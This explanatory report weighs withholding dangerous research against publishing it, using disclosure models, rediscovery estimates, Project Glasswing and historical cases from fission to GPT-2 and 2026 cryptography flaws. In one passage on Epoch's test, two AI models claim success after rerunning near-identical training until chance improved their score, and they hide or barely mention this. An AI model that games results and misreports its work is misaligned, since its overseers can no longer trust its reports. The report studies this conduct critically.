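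| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7 per cent of the time, about a quarter of its share with the wide ranges. So the shares depend partly on which values Commey chose to include and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Many results are also near ties, including 118 of the 642 combinations in which the defender window wins with the reference ranges.

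The amount of opportunistic misuse affects which option wins more than the speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access wins 2.5 per cent of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. It wins 25.3 per cent of the time when sophisticated attackers are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 per cent when they are fastest. Even if the colleague is right that serious attackers will get the capability anyway, the number of casual attackers a release would equip may matter more.

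### A head start for defenders

A defender window protects people only if the chosen defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Commey shows that the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>).

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ<sub>S</sub> = 4), the probability that defenders finish first within a one-year window is only about 0.11. Keeping the window open for ever would raise that only to 1/9, or 0.111. At the baseline values, where defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, the probability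 for a one-year window is 70 per cent. When defenders are slow, speeding them up can therefore help much more than lengthening the window.

Landolt and colleagues model the race in more detail. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. They estimated the chance of completing each step in a given week using a panel of five experts simulated by an AI model. By those estimates, an attacker using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average. A defender using the same model needs about ten to ship a patch, and users take about nine more to install it everywhere. But an attacker limited to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks on average, which gives the defender about an even chance of shipping first.

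In these simulations, defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers. Giving both sides a better AI model mostly speeds up attacks, and withholding it from both also leaves defenders without a lead. Early release to defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of the simulations for each new model. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 24 weeks. That length is much less certain than the benefit of a head start, because it depends on assumed losses from delay that the paper had no public data to estimate. For a researcher, telling nobody resembles withholding a model from both sides, while reporting privately to the vendor gives defenders a lead.

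Anthropic tried a defender window in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

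The effect on attacks is less clear. The number of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited didn't change measurably compared with other large firms outside China. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, because the firms disclosed many extra flaws that attackers weren't using. Mosk notes that attackers had probably prepared most of the 2026 attacks before the project began, so any benefit might appear later. The data also can't show whether users installed the patches.

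Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, have struggled to keep up with reports of flaws. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them and they had patched 75, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Checking the findings is also slow. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

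The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed out of 37,966 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this public record covers only open-source projects and excludes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products. The contrast suggests μ varies widely between defenders. A large vendor may make good use of a few months, while a volunteer maintainer may need help with repairs more than an earlier warning.

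Companies without access during a window don't necessarily lose. Outside researchers who had specialised in the participating firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, but Mosk finds that they reported about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Some of the benefit therefore reached companies without access. The excluded Chinese and Russian firms still had to rely on weaker models.

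### From released weights to a published paper

Commey's model needs some changes before it applies to a research paper. A laboratory can monitor how customers use a hosted model and cut them off, but a researcher can't control who uses a method after publishing it. Commey's baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights at once, whereas a paper's readers must first turn its method into software. A skilled attacker might do that in weeks, and a small company might never manage it. Leaving out the code is the closest equivalent to a removable safeguard, since it may stop casual attackers but only slows skilled ones.

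The waits also stop being independent, because a rival group's paper reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas attackers may steal a model while defenders go without. If one paper is enough and each of the ten groups publishes at a rate of 0.5 a year, together they add 5 to both of Commey's baseline rates. Attackers then wait 2.0 months on average and defenders 2.1, a difference of less than three days. Without the rival groups, defenders would wait about four and a half months longer than attackers. The colleague therefore can't fully rely on both objections to withholding, because the sooner others will publish, the less it matters that attackers have private routes and defenders don't.

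The researcher can use the same method to compare her options. Suppose the attacks need four papers and would cost $110 million in total, and one fix would prevent them all if installed in time. Defenders take about five months to install it, as in Commey's baseline, and nobody has warned them yet. If she tells no one, defenders start installing the fix when the first of the other groups publishes.

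| What she does | Chance that the fix comes before the attacks | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | 74% | $29 million |
| Tells nobody | 77% | $25 million |
| Tells only the defenders | 85% | $17 million |

Silence alone prevents about $4 million of damage compared with publishing. Telling the defenders privately prevents about $12 million, if none of them leaks the method. Most of the benefit comes from the early warning, which the researcher can give even though all ten other groups are certain to publish.

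How much a private report helps depends on how long the fix takes. If defenders need only a month, they will almost certainly finish before the attacks begin even if she publishes, and a private report raises their chance of finishing in time by less than two percentage points. If they need ten years, they will probably be too late whatever she does, and a private report raises their chance by less than three points. It helps most when they need about eight months, which is roughly how long the attacks would take to begin if she published today.

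## How soon others find the same result

The estimate that the researcher's silence would delay the attacks by 3.4 months assumed that each of the ten other groups takes two years on average to publish. If the average is ten years, the delay is 17 months, and if it is two months, the delay is about nine days. The value of her silence therefore depends on how soon rediscovery happens, meaning that someone finds a withheld result without learning it from its first finder.

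There is little direct evidence of how soon others find the same dangerous AI methods. The closest evidence comes from the history of science, software security, and AI systems that have recently worked on the same problems.

### Counting discoveries made twice

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. Darwin had kept natural selection largely to himself for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that multiple discoveries like these are the normal pattern in science. He thought many apparent exceptions arose because someone else was close but gave up after seeing the result in print.

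If Merton was right, publishing a result stops other researchers from going on to find it independently, so the record of published results leaves out rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened. When a result is withheld, rivals keep looking for it and may find it sooner than that record suggests.

Lists of famous coincidences have the opposite bias, because historians will probably never hear of a withheld result that nobody finds again. Suppose they could follow 20 withheld results for three years. Others find six of them, after an average of 18 months, and nobody finds the remaining 14. The 18-month average leaves out those 14. Together, the 20 results spent 51 years in secrecy (6 × 1.5 + 14 × 3), with only six rediscoveries. If the rate of rediscovery is constant, the average wait is 51/6, or eight and a half years.

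A better count needs dated records of the losers' work as well as the winners'. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found such records in structural biology, where teams deposit protein structures in a shared database, often before they publish, which makes it possible to identify the teams that lost a race. The database covers only projects that produced a structure, though, and structural biologists often compete for the same well-known targets. A researcher with an unexpected method may have fewer rivals.

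Even in a complete list of discoveries, the share with more than one finder would understate the chance that somebody else finds a particular researcher's result. Suppose that the number of finders per result averages one and follows a Poisson distribution, as it does for independent rare events. Then 42 per cent of the results that anyone finds have two or more finders, but a researcher who has just found one has a 63 per cent chance that somebody else finds it too. The second figure is higher because it counts each result once for every finder, so results with several finders get more weight. Average class size is likewise larger when averaged over pupils than over classes.

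### Software flaws found again

Computer security researchers have tried to measure how often others find the same software flaw, because governments sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws, and checked which of the flaws had since become public. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris searched bug records for flaws that more than one person had reported, and estimated a much higher rate of rediscovery.

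Both estimates could be right for the flaws they covered. Skilled people had built the private collection, and they had little reason to keep flaws that anyone could find. RAND also couldn't detect a rediscovery if the second finder kept it secret, as a criminal gang or a spy agency would. Bug records cover popular products that many people search at once, which makes duplicates more likely.

If others find a share *q* of flaws again within a year, and the rate stays constant, the average wait for rediscovery is −1/ln(1 − *q*) years. The table uses example values of *q*, not the results of either study.

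| Found again within a year | Found again within three months | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 19.5 years |
| 20% | 5.4% | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 16% | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 44% | 5 months |

If a vendor takes three months to write a patch, the risk that someone else finds the flaw in that time is small in the first row and large in the last.

The rate at which others find a flaw is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find, each with a discovery rate of 2 a year, and half are hard, each with a rate of 0.05 a year. A flaw that is still secret after a year is then 88 per cent likely to be a hard one, and will probably stay secret for much longer.

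Commey points out that a rival who needs several pieces to reach the same result has to wait for the slowest. If the rival needs three pieces that each take a year on average, and works on them at the same time, the average wait for all three is 22 months. If each piece depends on the one before, the average is three years. In both cases rediscovery becomes more likely as time passes, so a first year without it is little reassurance about the second.

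AI agents that search code in bulk should shorten the time before someone else finds the same flaw, but how much depends on whether the agents find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and two teams each find 1,000. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the teams will have about 100 in common, so a flaw found by one team has a 10 per cent chance of being found by the other. If both teams use the same AI model, and that model can find only 2,000 of the flaws, they will have about 500 in common. The total number of flaws that AI finds therefore doesn't show how likely others are to find the same ones. Companies that scan the same open-source projects could measure this by comparing their lists.

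The researcher's method for breaking into networks exploits more than one flaw. A rival who never thinks of her method might still find most of those flaws in some other way, which would be just as bad for the companies under attack.

### How soon comparable models follow

A rival can also reach the researcher's result by getting a stronger AI model, which may be able to do the same thing without her method. Another measure of rediscovery is therefore how long a restricted model's abilities take to become generally available.

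Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026. Less than three months later, a model it offered to the public had matched Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. By 16 June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Applied (2026).

Public access to Fable 5 did not last. On 26 June, Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model was off the market under a US export-control directive, and that OpenAI was giving its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to "trusted partners". Governments and companies can thus delay public access even after a comparable model exists, at least for models that run on the developer's computers.

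The comparison has other weaknesses. The two scores differ by five or six tasks, and a test on which models score about 95 per cent can hardly distinguish between them. Breaking into networks also takes more than programming skill. Above all, Anthropic built both models, so it had nothing to rediscover. One company took three months to release something similar, and a rival starting from scratch might have needed longer.

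Models with downloadable weights matter more to the researcher, because her method works on them and nobody can withdraw them. The best ones are some months behind the strongest public models. They are further behind the strongest models overall, because laboratories use some models privately before releasing them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI had an internal model that was "significantly more capable" than its GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

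Some people who can download a model also lack the hardware to run it. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model that needs so much computing power that users effectively gain access only once they have the means to run it. A well-funded attacker may therefore be months ahead of an ordinary one even after a public release.

The researcher's method may also become more dangerous as downloadable models improve, because the same method would direct a more capable model. If she withholds it for a year and a rival then publishes it, the attacks may start later but do more damage.

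### Two refutations of one hypothesis

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same major result at almost the same time. On 26 October 2026, both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with proofs that a computer had checked. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of choosing which variables are true and which are false so that every clause in a list is true. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve this problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

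*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery at both companies to 16 October but gives no source for OpenAI's date. If OpenAI's model came second, it was at most ten days behind. The announcement dates alone would be weaker evidence, because a company can rush out a result when it hears that a competitor is about to publish.

A constant rate of discovery probably doesn't explain the coincidence. If each company had always succeeded at a constant average rate of one refutation every 27 years, the probability of a second one within ten days of the first would be about 1 in 1,000. It is more likely that both companies' AI models became good enough at about the same time. Neither Commey's model nor the simple delay formula accounts for shared shocks like this.

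The age of an open problem is therefore a poor guide to how long its solution would stay secret. A mathematician who refuted the hypothesis in 2010 might have kept the proof to herself for sixteen years, but in October 2026 it might have stayed secret for less than two weeks. The researcher should ask which tools she used. If she found her method with an AI model that anyone can rent, the ten other groups can rent it too. Hall, for example, reports that two teams solved the same cryptography problem with the same model. If she had early access to a stronger model, her lead may last until the others get a comparable one.

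However, one coincidence isn't enough to estimate how often laboratories duplicate one another's results. Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that an internal OpenAI model had already solved 372 problems from various areas of mathematics. An estimate would require finding out how many of those problems another laboratory solved at about the same time. If there were none, the refutation would be the only match among 373 results.

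The two refutations also show that results can be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another. Either is enough to overturn the hypothesis, but neither provides a faster program. Anthropic calculates that its algorithm beats trying every possibility only for problems with more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions, but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. A rival's paper might similarly prove that the researcher's attack is possible, but with a method that works only on a toy network. She would no longer be the first to publish, but attackers would have gained very little.

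### A method that two models failed to reinvent

A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests the opposite. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an attempt to have AI models reinvent Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique that humans had recently discovered, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper on this technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

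Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human result. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain but made training much slower. Adjusted for the extra time, the figure was 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models nonetheless reported success, though they had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and Sol didn't mention it at all. A researcher who hears that a rival's AI agents have matched her result should therefore want to see evidence before she concludes that withholding it is pointless.

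Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the text. None matched the original score. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. This supports the compromise of publishing a finding without its code, since even someone with the full paper may not be able to make the method work.

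AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome in two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results.

AI models refuted a famous hypothesis but failed to reinvent a training technique, probably in part because their work on the hypothesis was easier to check. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, whereas testing a training technique takes long experiments whose results vary by chance. AI as Normal Technology notes that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that in much of AI research it is not.

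A network attack is closer to the proof, because an agent on a practice network can tell at once whether it has broken in. It can try thousands of variations and keep whatever works. Rivals will therefore probably find the researcher's method faster than Epoch's test would suggest. If she had instead discovered a way to make a model's propaganda more persuasive, rivals would need people to test it on, and her silence might delay them for longer.

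Epoch's test is limited because it covers a single technique and both models were already out of date when the results appeared. The models also had no evidence from a rival's success that a much better technique existed.

### What a rival learns from the news alone

News that a result exists can shorten a search even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a rival group thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cheap way into company networks exists. If one exists, each month of work has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, so the first month has a 2 per cent chance of success. If success is worth $1 million to the group and a month's work costs $100,000, the expected return on the first month is only $20,000, and the search isn't worth starting.

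Suppose the researcher now announces that she has found a cheap method but will not describe it. If the group believes her and can find the same method, its chance of success in the first month rises from 2 to 20 per cent, and its expected return rises to $200,000. The group then starts work and takes five months on average to succeed.

The news also affects what the group does after a failure. Without it, three months without success would lower the group's estimate of the chance that a method exists from 10 to about 5 per cent, and giving up would be sensible. A group that has heard the news can attribute the failures to bad luck or a wrong approach and continue. Similarly, attackers in Commey's model work harder to find a substitute when they expect effort to be more productive, which shortens their wait.

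Persistence seems to matter for AI models too. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and none worked. A staff member who wasn't a mathematician told it to try again, and after another day and a half it found a new lower bound. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conjecture after OpenAI told it not to give up. Neither was a controlled test, and the models might have succeeded on a second attempt without encouragement. But a rival who knows a solution exists has a better reason to keep their models running.

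In the clearest recent example, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous questions in mathematics. They set their new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours after the first agents started, it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the rumoured success of Anthropic's models: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

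The rumour that others had solved Navier–Stokes was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved only a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The rumour helped to start a search that went further than they had.

The time saved by the rumour is hard to estimate. OpenAI says it also made the attempt because its new model had improved sharply, so it might have tried the same problems a few weeks later anyway. OpenAI moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes only after the agents had solved another problem, about fluids without viscosity, so the rumour didn't lead the company straight there. The search cost millions of dollars, while Epoch spent thousands, so news of this kind is most useful to rivals who can afford to act on it.

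The two teams' work may not have been fully independent either. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI says that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release, but adds that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. A more ordinary explanation for the similar timing is that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier, as Quanta Magazine reports. If the researcher's method builds on a well-known paper, her rivals have probably read that paper too.

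For a researcher who withholds her method, the effect of news makes public warnings costly. Suppose none of the ten groups has the method yet and each would find and publish it at a rate of 0.5 a year, with four papers needed for the attacks. If word that a method exists doubles that rate, the attacks begin on average after:

- 11.5 months if she says nothing,
- 5.7 months if she announces that she has a method but withholds it,
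- 4 months if she publishes the method, which also reveals that it exists.

The announcement alone removes about three quarters of the delay that silence would have caused. The doubling is an assumption, and groups that already have the method would learn nothing from the news. But a public warning could easily do more harm than good if defenders don't act on it quickly.

How much a warning helps rivals also depends on its wording. OpenAI didn't know whether the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, so it set some agents to prove that they could and others to prove that they couldn't. If the rumour had included the answer, OpenAI could have set every agent to prove the correct one from the start. Rivals who hear that "a cheap method works on downloadable models" learn where to look, but "expect more automated attacks this year" gives them almost no new information. The researcher can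 give the public the second warning and give the first only to the vendors who have to write the patch.

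## Cases in which researchers withheld results

In 1939, physicists had to decide whether to publish dangerous findings about nuclear fission. Virologists faced the same choice over bird flu in 2011, as did OpenAI over GPT-2 in 2019 and two AI companies that found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. Who else had each result and what happened next are fairly well documented, but what would have happened if they had chosen differently is a matter of judgement.

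### Nuclear fission, 1939–42

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and they published it in January. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction might sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for the extra neutrons, and raised the possibility of not publishing any results.

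Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons at Columbia University in early March, as did Enrico Fermi's group there. Both groups sent papers to *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publishing them. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. When Szilard's allies asked the Paris group to withhold its later work, the group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related experiments in Washington. The Columbia papers came out in April. A week later the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5.

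That spring, physicists in Leningrad also found the neutrons, so at least four groups had the result within a couple of months. Once fission was public, physicists at any well-equipped laboratory knew what to measure next. Two days after the second Paris paper, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German army that uranium might make an immensely powerful explosive. If the Paris group had withheld its results, German physicists would probably have made the measurement themselves within months. Joliot-Curie's reply, an early version of the colleague's argument, was largely right.

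A narrower result stayed secret for longer. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, and found that graphite would work if it was pure enough. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but Szilard and George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him not to publish. That summer American journals began sending fission papers to a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit, which asked authors to delay publication.

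In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it was too high for a reactor. The German project relied instead on heavy water, nearly all of it from one plant in occupied Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked repeatedly. Fermi's team used graphite in the first reactor, which it started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

Historians such as Mark Walker doubt the common claim in popular accounts that Germany rejected graphite because the American measurements were not published. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result and told the army. The army judged that making graphite pure enough would cost too much, while heavy water seemed obtainable. Early in 1942 it also decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the project.

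Publishing the measurements would have shown the Germans that graphite worked, but they would still have had to pay for it and been a long way from a bomb, so the secrecy probably made no difference. It was still a sensible choice in 1940, when nobody in New York knew how much Germany would spend. Fermi gave up some credit for a few years, which mattered less than even a small chance of helping Germany build a bomb.

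Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for responses to his 1940 discovery about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April.

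Flerov's letter may not have mattered much. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, and Stalin's government had that information when it restarted uranium research in September 1942. But Flerov's inference was correct, and it points to a risk when a whole field withholds results. If all eleven groups stopped publishing at once, a careful reader might ask why, although nobody would notice one missing paper by the researcher with the network attack.

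### The H5N1 influenza papers, 2011–12

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

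That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The panel could not enforce its advice. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in similar work, which they extended to about a year.

In March 2012 the panel reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the danger more clearly and showed that it was smaller in one respect, since Fouchier's ferrets had not died when they caught the virus through the air. The panel also heard that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in birds. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting's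 agenda had favoured publication.

The reversal also had a practical cause. Redaction made sense only if the US government could send the missing details to the people who needed them, such as flu laboratories in countries with outbreaks. The government found no quick way to do this that satisfied export rules and public-records law. Fouchier also had to get a Dutch export licence before he could publish. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

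Withholding the details therefore delayed their publication by about half a year. Reviewers and editors already had them, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. Two groups had succeeded at around the same time with mostly established techniques, so other skilled virologists could probably have repeated the work even from a redacted paper. Redaction would have been a bigger obstacle for less skilled people, but they would also have struggled to use the full version.

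There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper, but this does little to show that publishing them was safe. If publication had added a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack every year, a risk that few people would accept, there would still be a 93 per cent chance of seeing no attack in the fourteen years since. The benefits are hard to measure too, because health agencies can act on a list of dangerous mutations only if they collect and sequence enough samples from birds.

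### GPT-2, 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training code and key parts of the dataset. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that the company feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam.

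OpenAI released a 345-million-parameter version in May and offered larger ones to partners working on countermeasures. It released a still larger version in August and the full model on 5 November. Some critics thought the company was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Crootof suggests guarding against that kind of pretext by being open about what a system can do and why its makers are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge the reasons.

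OpenAI had already published a description of how GPT-2 worked, so the main barrier to copying it was the cost of training. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied free. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that others could do the same, and that language models were the best tools for detecting text written by language models. By 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a comparable model in a day for $672.

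Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had already announced in June 2019 that he had built a version of the full model and would release it on 1 July. He then changed his mind. Crootof reports that he did so to help establish norms of responsible release.

Leahy's restraint made little difference to access. Gokaslan and Cohen published 52 days after his planned date, so he delayed the arrival of a full-sized copy by at most about seven weeks, and his own version seems to have been weaker than OpenAI's. No one could have known in June how long the delay would be. His case is an example of partial replacement, in which others step in, but only after a delay.

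The effect on norms is harder to judge, though several developers became more cautious. Grover's developers initially decided against releasing the largest version of their fake-news model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people might misuse it. AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter model on the grounds that Grover and GPT-2 were already available at that size.

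A norm of this kind can achieve less if developers reason as AI21 did. If every developer releases only models that match the largest public one, no release after the first adds much danger, but a single developer that releases a larger model raises the limit for everyone. Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, which built open versions of OpenAI's later models and released one larger than GPT-2 in March 2021.

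When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Such evidence would have been hard to find, because nobody can watch what people do with a downloaded model. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so the last stage of the delay withheld only a slight improvement in credibility.

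In hindsight, OpenAI correctly predicted the kinds of harm language models would cause but expected them too soon. People have since used language models for spam, impersonation and propaganda on a large scale, mostly with much stronger systems than GPT-2, whose text tends to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. Releasing everything in February 2019 would probably have led to somewhat more junk text that year and made little other difference. The delay gave researchers nine months to work on detection. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but because it was trained on GPT-2, it was of limited use against later models.

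### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI gave few details about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December 2026. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or give the exact dates of discovery. A date might help a rival guess which AI model found the weaknesses, and therefore how capable a model must be to find them.

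Much of this came out anyway. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the next day that cryptographers suspected a link to P-256, a widely used form of elliptic curve cryptography, the family of methods that protects web browsing, banking and cryptocurrencies. By 8 December, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the *New York Times* had reported that the attack was on elliptic curves, apparently affected only a weaker version, and needed no quantum computer. A rival who reads these reports knows that a flaw exists and roughly where to look for it.

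The same report says that Anthropic found the weakness in October and that OpenAI largely replicated it in November. If OpenAI worked without hints, a second laboratory needed only about a month, but both companies have models that few others can match.

#### The government's part

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, then consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, urged the most sensitive government networks to adopt post-quantum cryptography immediately, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said, "that discovery is new, and that discovery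 is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), but he saw no immediate threat.

The NSA is an awkward recipient for such a report because it spies on encrypted communications as well as protecting them. A vendor mainly wants to fix a flaw that a researcher reports, but an intelligence agency might also want to use it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency's public warning came sooner than the companies had expected, so the NSA doesn't seem to have put its own access first in this case.

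The government seems to have gone further than advising on disclosure. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October and Google's in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. The agency has pushed back against the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). One US official told the *New York Times* that the agency didn't believe it could legally impose binding restrictions.

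Goldwasser distinguishes withholding a result from pausing research. She supports caution about disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems. But she opposes slowing discovery, partly because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the field's freedom, but her distinction holds regardless of that interest.

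The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) that a pause gains between a few months and a year or two. The drawback is that defenders no longer learn in advance what is going to break. Meanwhile, AI models keep improving, so the weaknesses get easier for everyone else to find. He would still accept a pause if the consequences of a break were bad enough.

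The researcher with the network attack has already made her discovery, so she can follow Goldwasser's advice without depriving defenders of anything they need. A vendor can prepare for the weakness once she reports it, which would be impossible if nobody had looked for it.

#### Publishing against buying time

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, wants the findings published. According to ifeng, he argues that disclosure, rather than vagueness, improves security. He expects other researchers to reproduce the findings soon using AI systems without such restrictions, and thinks some may already have done so. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, agrees that there are signs others could reproduce them, but still sees a benefit in keeping them secret for now to give defenders time.

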